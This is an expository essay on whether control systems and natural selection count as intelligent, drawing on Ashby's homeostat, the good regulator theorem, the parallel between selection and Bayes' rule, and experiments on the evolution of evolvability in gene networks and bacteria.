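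If that is right, a machine can amplify intelligence much as a steam engine amplifies strength. A stoker uses little power to shovel coal, and the burning coal then drives a factory. Similarly, a person can make a small selection that starts a larger one. Ashby imagined needing a plumber and knowing of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one out of two, or 1 bit. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. The homeostat's designer likewise specifies only that the magnets should stay near the centre, and the machine finds which of the 390,625 settings will keep them there.

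Ashby used his machine to answer the old argument that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than its designer. He had specified the test that a setting must pass, but he didn't know which settings would pass it. He hoped a larger machine could do a similar search for an economy. People would name the result they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and the machine would look for the arrangement that produced it.

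But the plumber example makes amplification look easier than it is. The secretary can select one number out of 50,000 only because somebody has already compiled an alphabetical directory. Without it, she would have to dial numbers and ask whoever answered. The homeostat has no directory, so it has to get its information by trial and error.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby expressed a related limit as the law of requisite variety. Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or hot, and a controller can turn on a heater, turn on a cooler or leave both off. The table gives the room's temperature in each case.

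| Weather | Heater on | Both off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild | 25 °C | 20 °C | 15 °C |
| Hot | 30 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |

With all three responses, the controller can hold the room at 20 °C whatever the weather. If the cooler breaks, it has two responses for three kinds of weather, so it has to use the same response for at least two of them. Within any column of the table, each kind of weather gives a different temperature, so the room must have at least two temperatures over the year, whatever the controller chooses. If the controller has only one response, the room will have three temperatures.

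In general, if no response gives the same result for two different disturbances, the number of different results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law in this form:

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here $V(E)$ is the variety of results, $V(D)$ the variety of disturbances and $V(R)$ the variety of the regulator's responses. $K$ is the variety that passive buffers, such as the thick walls of a house, remove without responding to anything. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, which relies on its shell, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust differently.

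If its wires are crossed, a thermostat has no response, but the homeostat can try other connections. The homeostat can therefore cope with more disturbances in a definite sense, because one can count the responses available to each machine. But Ashby's law of requisite variety only limits how well a controller can regulate with a given number of responses. A controller with enough responses could still choose the wrong one, such as turning on the heater in hot weather.

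A controller needs information about the weather to match its responses to it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a second reading of the law, in which the available information limits the amount of appropriate selection. A machine can select more than its designer did only if it gets the extra information from a source other than its designer.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

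A temperature controller that never makes a mistake turns on the heater when it is cold, the cooler when it is hot, and neither when it is mild. Someone who saw only its switches could work out the weather. Conant and Ashby (1970) turned this observation into a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They argued that modeling the regulated system is necessary, though designers had treated it as optional, and they extended this conclusion to the living brain.

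Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than their paper's title suggests, because it covers only regulators that are both as successful and as simple as possible. For example, a room might have two identical heaters and a controller that tosses a coin on cold days to decide which one to use. The controller keeps the room at 20 °C, but the weather no longer determines which heater it turns on. A simpler regulator would always use the same heater and work equally well. Once all such needless choices are removed, the regulator has exactly one response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof therefore covers only some good regulators. It doesn't apply to the controller with the coin, even though that controller regulates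 the temperature as well as any other.

The word "model" also suggests more than the theorem proves. The 1970 abstract describes the regulator as isomorphic with the system, which would normally mean that their states match one to one. But a heater may respond in the same way to a frost and a chilly evening, so that one response covers two states. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) instead describes the regulator as a homomorphic image, a simplified copy in which several states can merge into one. Even this is only a list of what to do in each case and, unlike a weather forecast, need not predict anything.

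Two further assumptions limit what we can conclude about animals or thermostats. The original theorem assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which no animal does. It also measures success by how little the outcome varies, so a controller that kept a room at exactly 35 °C would count as perfect. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that carry out their tasks with no apparent model inside them.

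Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that avoids these restrictions. They consider an agent that acts on its surroundings, receives a signal back and changes its internal state. An observer chooses which situations count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good situations that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. The observer can consistently interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as signals arrive.

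A simple thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by 1 °C a minute while the thermostat is on and cools by 1 °C a minute while it is off. The thermostat switches on when it reads 19 °C, switches off at 21 °C, and stays as it was at 20 °C. Once it is running normally, the room is at 19 or 20 °C whenever it is on, and at 20 or 21 °C whenever it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. Someone who held that belief and knew the heater was running would expect the next reading to be 20 or 21 °C. If the reading is 21 °C, the thermostat switches off, and the belief attached to "off" is consistent with that reading.

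The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer has to give it a single unchanging belief, roughly that everything is in order. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. They put a detective at the other extreme, because the beliefs attributed to the detective change with each discovery as he questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The thermostat comes just above the doorstop, with two beliefs. The homeostat comes higher, because the position of its switches depends on what has happened to it, including which connections an experimenter has reversed. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

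A stronger result covers agents that can do many different things. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) argue that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must have learned a model of its world. They show how to recover the model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. In an artificial neural network, the policy is a function of the network's internal activity, so that activity must contain the model too. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents whose own choices are partly random. The result doesn't apply to the thermostat or the homeostat, because each has a single task. The need for a model in this stronger sense seems to come from having many goals rather than from being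 good at one.

### Is a sieve intelligent?

If intelligence is the power of appropriate selection, a garden sieve, an example Ashby himself used, appears to have some. A gardener picks a sieve with the right mesh, and the sieve picks out the stones. If the gardener tips in 10,000 pieces, half soil and half stone, the sieve sorts every one, which comes to about 10,000 bits of selection. By amount of selection alone, the sieve is far more intelligent than the secretary, who managed 15.6 bits.

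Requiring the selection to be appropriate would exclude the sieve, because only the gardener wants the stones out. But it would also exclude the thermostat and the homeostat, because only the householder wants the room at 20 °C and only Ashby wanted the magnets in the middle. Requiring a system to use information efficiently doesn't help either, because a sieve makes one simple comparison for each piece and wastes very little.

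A better reply is that the result of the sieve's selection doesn't affect how it selects. If wet soil clogs the holes, or this year's stones are small enough to fall through, the sieve does exactly what it did before. A sieve that changed its mesh whenever stones turned up in the flower bed would be ultrastable, and it could get the stones out of several kinds of soil. Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that selection by itself is intelligence. Intelligence would instead require selecting among ways of reaching a goal when the present way has failed, which is close to what James required. The sieve and the thermostat have none of this ability, and the homeostat has a little.

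Part of the objection still holds, because the homeostat's second level is a kind of sieve that lets some settings through and rejects the others. The homeostat can change its connections but not its method of searching, so if all 390,625 settings fail, it will keep stepping through them. A person might instead rewire the machine, or look for the experimenter who keeps reversing the connections. The limit of 45 degrees is also fixed. If Ashby had set it at 5 degrees, the machine would have rejected some settings that it kept, and it had no way to find out which limit was better.

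## Does natural selection solve problems, or only appear to?

In February 1858 the British naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace wrote *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, and soon sent it to Charles Darwin. The essay set out the principle of natural selection, which Wallace had discovered independently. He noted that animals often make up for a defect in one organ with strength in another, as when a bird has weak feet but powerful wings. He argued that this happens because varieties with an uncompensated defect soon die out. He called the action of this principle "exactly like that of the centrifugal governor of the steam engine", which corrects irregularities almost before they show.

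A century later, in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972) read Wallace's account as describing a feedback loop like the governor's and credited Wallace with "the first cybernetic model". He concluded that selection acts mainly to keep a species as it is. He was also willing to call any unit that shows trial and error a mental system, and he described the variety within a wild population as one half of such a system.

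The comparison to a governor fits only part of Wallace's essay. Wallace was arguing for the claim in his title, that varieties can keep moving away from the original type with no definite limit, whereas a governor that let the engine run a little faster every year would be broken. A governor also corrects the engine it is attached to, but selection doesn't correct individual animals. An antelope with weak legs keeps them until a cat catches it, and selection changes the herd only by removing that antelope.

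### Variation, testing and retention

Natural selection occurs when heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave. According to *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a Darwinian process needs replicating units, heritable variation and selection, and can run in any material that sustains them. Such a process amounts to a search in which mutation supplies new variants, the environment tests them, and reproduction retains the successful ones, so later mutations start from those. Ashby showed with his arithmetic on trial and error that this retention matters enormously.

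A population tests thousands of variants at once. It also has more memory than Ashby's homeostat, because a variant that did well in past conditions can survive in small numbers and spread again if those conditions return.

Such a search can look resourceful, as when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic. Some populations acquire an enzyme that breaks up the drug, some acquire a pump that expels it, and in others the molecule that the drug attacks changes. If chemists alter the drug so that the enzyme no longer works, the bacteria may still become resistant through the pump. By William James's outward test, a population of bacteria seems to do better than a thermostat.

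### The match with Bayes' rule

The simplest mathematical model of selection has a single rule. If $x_i$ is the share of variant $i$ in the population, $w_i$ its fitness and $\bar{w}$ the average fitness of the whole population, then its share in the next generation is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

Suppose a population of beetles is 90% brown, 9% green and 1% black, and that for every offspring a brown beetle leaves, a green one leaves 1.2 and a black one 1.5. The average fitness is then 0.900 + 0.108 + 0.015 = 1.023.

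| Variety | Old share | Fitness | Share × fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| Green | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Black | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

One generation changes the population little, though the share of black beetles grows by nearly half. If the fitnesses stay the same, about 88% of the beetles are black and 2% are brown after 20 generations.

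Bayes' rule has the same form. It gives the probability that someone should assign to each of several hypotheses after seeing some evidence:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H_i)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $i$, before the evidence is seen, $P(E \mid H_i)$ is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true (its likelihood), and $P(E)$ is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior probabilities. For example, a bag might contain coins of which 90% are fair, 9% land heads 60% of the time and 1% land heads 75% of the time. A woman draws a coin, tosses it and gets heads. The three likelihoods, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, are in the same proportion as the beetles' fitnesses, so she should now assign the three kinds of coin probabilities of 0.880, 0.106 and 0.015. After 20 heads in a row, she should be about 88% sure that she has the most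 biased kind.

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed the match between natural selection and Bayesian updating. John O. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, argues that any process involving a Bayesian update is by definition Bayesian inference. He concludes that natural selection is Bayesian inference because it involves such an update, and that inference isn't confined to human minds.

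But the same arithmetic describes savings. If someone has £90, £9 and £1 in three accounts that pay 0%, 20% and 50% interest, then after a year the accounts hold 0.880, 0.106 and 0.015 of the total. By Campbell's definition, this change in shares counts as an inference. Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the equation describes any proportional growth followed by division by the total. Shalizi had said that Bayesian updating follows the equation for selection, rather than the reverse.

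Bayes' rule is the narrower of the two. How well a variant does can depend on how common the others are, as when black beetles thrive only until birds learn to look for them. Akyıldız (2017) notes in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, as Harper does, that likelihoods don't depend on the other probabilities in this way. For example, a fair coin lands heads half the time no matter how many people suspect it is biased.

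Another difference between the coins and the beetles is that the woman can be wrong. She can be 88% sure that her coin is biased when it isn't, but no variety of beetle is the true one. When 88% of the beetles are black, someone who knows the equation can infer a good deal about where they have been living, just as a geologist can infer the course of an old river from its gravel. The population carries information in that sense, but a belief must also be able to misrepresent something, and nothing in the equation allows for that.

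The match also leaves out mutation. If a variant's share is zero, multiplying it by any fitness leaves it at zero, just as a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Selection alone therefore can't produce a blue beetle in a population that has none. Akyıldız showed that adding mutation to the equation corresponds to adding the prediction step used in tracking a hidden moving object. A navigator in fog, for example, first estimates how far the ship has drifted since the last sighting, then corrects the estimate when a lighthouse appears. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* likewise pairs mutation with prediction and selection with correction. The likeness is limited, because a navigator's estimate uses knowledge of currents, while mutations spread out in all directions whether or not the surroundings are changing.

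Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, ask whether the equations for natural selection and Bayesian inference match merely because both are so simple. They extend the match to populations with several levels, such as genes within cells within organisms, which correspond to Bayesian models with several layers of hypotheses. This extension makes coincidence less likely and may let biologists borrow useful mathematics. It doesn't identify anything in evolution that holds beliefs, since the added evolutionary terms are still population shares and growth rates.

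Iacovacci proposes treating natural selection as an experiment rather than as Bayesian inference. When a bacterium divides and one copy has a mutation, the parent serves as the control and the mutant as the treated case, because the two share the rest of their genes and their surroundings. The difference in their fitness is the effect of the mutation. This works best for asexual organisms in an unchanging environment, and it makes mutation central, which Bayes' rule does not. But nobody reads the result of the experiment. If the mutant does better, the only consequence is that there are more like it.

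### Should trial and error count as intelligence?

Biologists have a particular reason to avoid the word "intelligence". Big Questions Online's *Is There a Role for Intelligence in Evolution?* (2016) explains that talk of intelligence in evolution reminds them of Intelligent Design, the pseudoscientific movement that attributes living things to a designer. Watson (2016), in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, also rejects a supernatural creator but asks whether there could be intelligence in evolution that isn't supernatural. His answer rests on the possibility that evolution improves its own variation.

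Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019), in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, think the reluctance to call evolution intelligent is a prejudice. They blame the slow progress towards general artificial intelligence on assumptions that fit only human beings, and single out the failure to recognise Darwinian evolution as intelligent. Such a prejudice could explain why people would overlook intelligence in evolution if it were there, but it can't establish that it is there. An opponent could also say that the prejudice lies in calling evolution intelligent, because people tend to see a clever mind at work in nature.

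The psychologist Donald Campbell made a better argument in 1960. He proposed that all real gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention. By "blind" he meant that trials that will work are no more likely to occur than trials that won't. He argued that this applies even to an experienced mechanic, who doesn't loosen parts at random to fix a dead engine, because the mechanic's shortcuts are themselves knowledge that someone once gained through blind trials. If he was right, the mechanic and natural selection use the same basic method, but the mechanic has more shortcuts.

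B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist, drew a similar parallel with learning. A rat in a cage makes various movements, one of which happens to press a lever that delivers food, and the rat then presses the lever more often. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, reports Skinner's view that this and natural selection are two instances of one causal principle, selection by consequences. On that view, anyone who credits the rat with a little intelligence for learning this way would need to explain why evolution doesn't deserve the same credit.

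Borgstede cites the objection that the parallel between learning and natural selection is misleading because natural selection produced the mechanisms of learning. That is true, but it doesn't settle much, since a process and its product can work in the same way. His own mathematical model points to a more important difference. To treat learning as selection, he has to treat the rat as its own offspring from one moment to the next, and to replace fitness with something that predicts it, such as food. The rat can respond to food because it can taste it. Natural selection doesn't depend on a stand-in for fitness, since a variant that leaves more offspring becomes more common.

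The two also differ in what happens after a failure. A rat that presses the wrong lever can press another. In evolution, the unsuccessful trial is an animal, and it usually leaves few descendants or none. If anything learns in evolution, it must be the population or the lineage, which is the line of descent treated as one thing that persists across generations.

Selection can also produce order without anything we would call learning. Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, gives the example of the solar system, where the planets move in an orderly way partly because most objects that moved otherwise fell into the sun or left the system. This selection only sorts, as a sieve does. Planets don't have offspring that inherit their orbits with small changes, so the sorting can't build on itself. Reproduction separates the evolution of an eye from the sorting of orbits, so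 the case for intelligence in evolution has to rest on it.

### How slow is the search?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, thinks evolution is simple enough for us to calculate how stupid it is. In his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he writes that a mutation that gives its bearer 3% more offspring on average has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population.

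In a population of constant size, each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, and the mutant leaves 1.03. But these are averages, and a single animal can easily drown or miss the mating season. If such accidents are independent (so that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution), the mutant has about a 36% chance of leaving no offspring. Each of its first few descendants runs almost the same risk. For a small advantage $s$, the chance that the mutation survives these early accidents and spreads is about $2s$, which gives the 6%. So the same useful mutation has to arise about 17 times on average before it spreads once.

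Even then it takes a long time to reach the whole population. In a population of $N$ individuals the average is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations, which for 100,000 individuals and an advantage of 3% comes to about 770. At 25 years to a generation, that would be more than 19,000 years. Waiting for the mutation can take longer still. If it occurs once in 10 million births, it turns up in this population about once in 100 generations, and 17 occurrences take some 1,700.

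These figures describe the spread of one mutation, but many can spread at the same time, especially where sexual reproduction combines useful mutations from different parents. The figures can therefore overstate how slow evolution is compared with an engineer, who can try and discard an improvement within hours. Speed also depends on the organism, and bacteria that divide every half hour go through about 770 generations in 16 days. Someone who takes a year over a chess problem may still solve it, so slowness alone is a poor objection to the claim that evolution solves problems.

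Natural selection also gets little information from each trial, which is more telling. An engineer who examines a collapsed bridge can often find the bolt that failed. When an antelope dies young, its genes become slightly rarer, whether it had weak legs, poor eyesight or bad luck. Selection can separate these causes only through repetition across many animals.

### No way round the fence

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins accepted that natural selection produces things that look designed but insisted that it has no foresight. A variant spreads or disappears because of how well its carriers survive and reproduce now, whether or not it would be useful a thousand generations later.

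Natural selection's lack of foresight can leave a population stuck. Suppose an animal would do 10% better with two particular mutations together, but 5% worse with either one alone. A breeder who knew this could keep breeding the worse animals for a few generations until the second mutation appeared. Under natural selection, animals with only one mutation become rarer, their share halving about every 14 generations. Biologists say such a population is at a local optimum, because every small change reduces fitness although a larger one would increase it.

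The vertebrate eye is a common example. The nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in them, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus, the fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot. Small changes can sharpen a vertebrate's eye, but nobody has found a series of them that would turn the retina round without making the eye worse at some stage.

The dog at the fence faces the same difficulty, and in such cases selection does no better than James's iron filings. Populations do sometimes get past the obstacle by luck. In a small population, a harmful mutation can become common by chance and still be there when a second mutation arises, or the climate can change so that the intermediate form is no longer at a disadvantage. But researchers who run detour experiments try not to count lucky successes as intelligence.

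The bacteria with their enzymes and pumps now look less resourceful. They evolved resistance in several ways because several were within a mutation or two, or available through genes from other bacteria. When the only route to a solution passes through something worse, evolution usually fails to reach it, however near it is. Evolution has some intelligence by the outward test, since it finds new means when others fail, but it has very little of a person's ability to backtrack and try another route.

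### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett called this mixture of achievement and blindness "competence without comprehension". He liked to quote an angry critic of Darwin from 1868, who complained that the theory let absolute ignorance take the place of absolute wisdom in making things. Dennett thought the critic had understood the theory perfectly and that the theory was true. He compared Darwin's idea with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Selection likewise produces a bird's wing although nothing in the process understands flight.

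Opponents of evolutionary intelligence often borrow Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", but in doing so they concede a good deal to the other side. Anyone who defines intelligence by what a system achieves in varied conditions can accept the phrase, because that definition doesn't require comprehension. Those who do require it will deny that evolution is intelligent, and must then decide how to classify a person who catches a ball without understanding how. Dennett himself held that comprehension isn't a separate ingredient and that it builds up gradually from many competences. On that view, evolution is low on the scale because its competence depends so little on anything like a model of the problem.

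Wallace thought the term "natural selection" caused confusion. In 1866 he wrote to Darwin that it was a metaphor, because even a personified Nature "does not so much select special variations as exterminate the most unfavourable ones". Ashby would not have thought this disqualified natural selection, since he thought geniuses also owe their success to discarding bad ideas. But a genius discards an idea because it fails to do something the genius wanted, and it is hard to say what natural selection could want.

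### Is fitness a goal?

The obvious candidate is fitness. In the example of the beetles, average fitness rises in one generation from 1.023 to about 1.028. Iacovacci divides any such change into a part due to selection and a part due to mutation:

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,\tau]}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term is the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. It can't be negative, so if each variety's fitness stays fixed, selection alone never lowers the average. In the second term, $\tau$ is the average effect of new mutations on the fitness of a variety's offspring, and $\mathrm{E}$ means the average over the population. If one beetle in a hundred were born with a new mutation that lowered its fitness by 0.6 on average, the second term would be −0.006, enough to cancel the gain of about 0.005 from selection. Above a certain rate of mutation,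 selection can no longer preserve even the fittest variety.

A heater can also fail to warm a room with an open window, so this doesn't show that fitness isn't a goal. Cases in which selection itself lowers average fitness are stronger evidence against the idea. Suppose each tree in a forest of short trees leaves 10 seedlings, while a tall tree among them gets more light and leaves 12. Once all the trees are tall, none gets extra light, and each leaves only 8 because growing a tall trunk takes resources. A short tree in their shade would leave 6. Tall trees leave more seedlings than short ones at each stage, so they take over, and the average falls from 10 to 8, whereas a system aiming at high average fitness would have kept the trees short.

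Bateson suggested that selection may, at a higher level, hold a more complex variable, survival, constant. But selection in the forest would keep favouring height even if growing taller made the whole species more likely to die out in the next drought. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, even though selection acted on them until they died out.

Particular traits fit the idea of a goal better. Suppose birds that lay five eggs raise the most young, because birds that lay seven can't feed all their chicks and birds that lay three start with too few. Selection then holds the average near five, and returns it there if a storm blows in a flock of birds that lay seven. This fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour, and is what Wallace had in mind when he wrote about the governor.

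But no part of the population stores the number five. A thermostat's setting stays the same when the weather changes, whereas the birds' number depends on how much food there is and might rise to six over a run of good summers. Fitness isn't a setting either. It is a count of offspring, or an expected count, and selection doesn't compare it with a target. So selection can't fall short of its own standard, as a thermostat with a faulty sensor falls short of its owner's.

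Natural selection can solve problems, if that means producing a working solution where there was none before. A wing keeps a bird in the air whether or not the process that produced it was intelligent. But the problems belong to the animals. Antelopes need to outrun cheetahs and cheetahs need to catch antelopes, and over many generations selection makes both faster.

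## Can evolution learn from its past?

The standard objection to calling evolution a learner is that natural selection can't apply past experience to new situations, as a person who can drive three cars can usually drive a fourth. Selection has no foresight, so by this argument a population that has adapted to three climates should be no better prepared for a fourth than one that has always lived in the same climate.

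Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, disagreed. They pointed out that learning, too, can proceed by small improvements, and suggested that an ability to learn might explain how evolution produces apparently intelligent designs. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, had already set out the argument in detail. Selection acts on the links between genes as well as on traits. Genes turn one another up and down, so a mutation in one gene may change several parts of the body or none, depending on how the genes are connected. Mutations can still occur at random, but past selection has shaped the connections that determine their effects. If those connections turn random mutations into useful variants more often than before, selection has improved evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

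### How traits become linked

A hypothetical bird has four traits, each of which can be large (+1) or small (−1). Selection favours thick plumage and a thick layer of fat in cold places, and thin ones in warm places. It favours a deep beak and strong jaw muscles when the food is hard seeds, and a slender beak and weak jaw muscles when it is insects. The bird's lineage has spent equal time in three environments.

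| Environment | Plumage | Fat | Beak | Jaw muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, hard seeds | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cold, insects | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Warm, hard seeds | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A positive link between two traits makes them develop alike, and a negative link makes them develop in opposite directions. In the cold, a mutation that strengthens the positive link between plumage and fat helps both to grow thick, so its carriers do slightly better at once. In the warm, the same link helps both to stay thin. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the values that selection currently favours for two traits, the link $b_{ij}$ between them tends to change in proportion to their product:

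$$\Delta b_{ij} \propto s_i\,s_j$$

The product for plumage and fat is 1 in all three environments, so the average is 1. The product for plumage and beak is 1, −1 and −1, which averages −1/3. Neuroscientists call this rule Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two nerve cells gets stronger when both are active together. The process requires no foresight, because each change to a link spreads only if it helps at the time.

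The links affect what later mutations do. As the bird develops, each trait receives a push from every other trait, equal to the strength of the link times the other trait's value, and it becomes large if the pushes add up to more than zero. Suppose the lineage is living on hard seeds in a warm place when the climate turns cold. A single mutation that makes the plumage thick is now enough to thicken the fat too, which would take a second mutation if the traits weren't linked. The fat receives a push of 1 from the plumage and −1/3 each from the beak and the jaw, for a total of 1/3, so it thickens. The beak and jaw stay as they were, and the bird has recovered a whole form that suited its ancestors.

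The links can also produce a form that no ancestor had. If a bird lineage that eats insects in a cold place moves somewhere warm, a single mutation for thin plumage also thins the fat and leaves the beak slender. Such a bird suits a warm place with insects, although its lineage had never lived in one before. Watson and colleagues describe simulated gene networks that can reproduce several forms that selection favoured in the past and combine parts of them in new ways.

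This can help evolution escape the local optima that trap simple selection, because a link can cause two necessary changes at once. But it can do so only if selection has favoured the two changes together before, so a lineage facing a wholly new problem remains stuck.

### Remembering too much

The link of −1/3 between plumage and beak in the example is a mistake. It exists only because climate and food happened to favour opposite values in two of the three environments, and nothing about cold weather makes a deep beak a disadvantage. As a result, the pushes on the fat add up to 5/3 in a bird suited to cold and insects, but only 1/3 in one suited to cold and hard seeds. Mutations will therefore disrupt the second form more easily, even though it is just as good in its own environment.

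In machine learning, over-fitting means that a system fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same kind, like a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, looked for the same failure in simulated evolution. They used insect-like creatures with four body parts, each with two useful states. Front wings, for example, could be present or absent. Eight combinations of these states made up a family of targets, but the creatures evolved under only three of them. The environment switched among these three at regular intervals over a run of 24 million generations.

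| Generations between switches | Forms that development came to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | Only the first target |

No speed of switching produced the whole family of eight. With a switch every 20,000 generations, the match to all eight improved at first and then got worse, while the match to the three familiar targets kept improving. Neural networks show the same pattern when they over-fit from being trained for too long.

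Engineers have remedies for it, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried the evolutionary counterparts. One was to vary the targets slightly at random, which slowed the over-fitting without preventing it. The others charged the creatures for their links. Fitness became

$$f = b - \lambda c$$

where $b$ measures how well the adult matches the current target, $c$ is the cost of the links and $\lambda$ sets how much the cost matters. When the cost rose with the square of each link's strength, the match to the full set stopped getting worse, but at least one of the eight forms remained out of reach. When it rose in direct proportion to strength, the creatures produced all eight, five of which selection had never favoured.

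In the bird example, a squared penalty reduces strong links a lot and weak ones hardly at all, so accidental links shrink but survive. A proportional penalty reduces every link by the same amount. If that amount is 1/3, the link between plumage and fat falls from 1 to 2/3, and the accidental link between plumage and beak disappears. Birds suited to each of the four combinations of climate and food are then equally easy to produce.

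These simulations overcome the objection in principle, since selection without foresight prepared a lineage for conditions it hadn't met. But the targets consisted of independent parts, and having few links works best for targets like that. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty on links. A penalty of 0.22 gave the perfect result, but at 0.4 the creatures learned nothing. Real gene networks face a penalty too, because a cell has to make the proteins that regulate its genes, but nobody has shown that it usually falls in the useful range.

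Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues the opposite, starting from the discovery that very large artificial networks often generalise better than medium-sized ones. As a network grows, its errors on new examples first fall, then rise to a peak when it has just enough adjustable connections to fit its training data exactly. Beyond that point they fall again, apparently because many different settings fit the data and training tends to find the simple ones. Frank expects the same pattern in gene networks, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and animals better than yeast. He offers no new data, and his prediction is hard to test because yeast and bacteria differ in much besides the size of their gene networks.

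### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested whether living lineages could improve in this way. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has two types that each create conditions favouring the other. One type makes large amounts of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of a still liquid. Mutants that make no cellulose do well in an established mat. When these mutants grow alone, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, and mat-formers at the surface regain the advantage.

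Each lineage began with a single mat-forming type in a glass vial and had six days to produce mutants of the other type. The researchers then moved one mutant colony to a fresh vial, where it had three days to produce mat-formers again. Since only one colony went into each vial, every switch needed a new mutation. A lineage that failed to produce the required type died out, and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced it. There were four groups of eight lineages, and lineages competed only within their group.

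Selection therefore worked on two timescales. Within a vial it favoured cells that grew well, and from one vial to the next it favoured lineages whose cells readily mutated into the other type.

One group died out at its 48th switch. In two others, descendants of a cell with a broken DNA-repair gene took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose about 300-fold and 350-fold. Such a lineage switches more reliably because mutations of every kind are more common in it, including harmful ones.

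The remaining group evolved a more specific solution. Over 80 switches, its mutations became concentrated in one regulatory gene, especially in a stretch of seven DNA letters near its start. A cell reads a gene in groups of three letters, so one extra copy of the seven garbles everything after it and disables the gene, which turns the cell into a mat-former. Losing that copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because 21 extra letters are a multiple of three. Repeated sequences are easy to miscopy because a strand of DNA can slip and pair with the wrong repeat, and more repeats give more chances to slip. In cells with five extra copies, the site mutated about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not increase. After mutations at this site became common, the share of lineages dying at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

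The site's history is the paper's best evidence that selection needs no foresight to produce such a thing. Before the repeats took hold, the gene had gone through 24 mutations that alternately disabled and restored it. Several of the restoring mutations made the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as the ancestor did. Cells tend to make more copying errors in DNA that they read often, so these mutations also made the first duplication of the seven letters more likely. Yet each had spread because it produced the type of cell needed at that switch.

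In a further experiment, Barnett and colleagues founded 32 new lineages from a type with one extra copy of the sequence. They made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every day. Lineages that made the first switch by losing their extra copy all died at the next one. Those that had instead gained copies survived. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

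### Foresight or stored hindsight?

*Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, a press text from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, presents these results as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. But the paper itself calls evolution by natural selection a blind process and claims only that mutation "appears to anticipate" environmental change. Rainey likewise spoke of "what appears to be 'foresight'" in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*.

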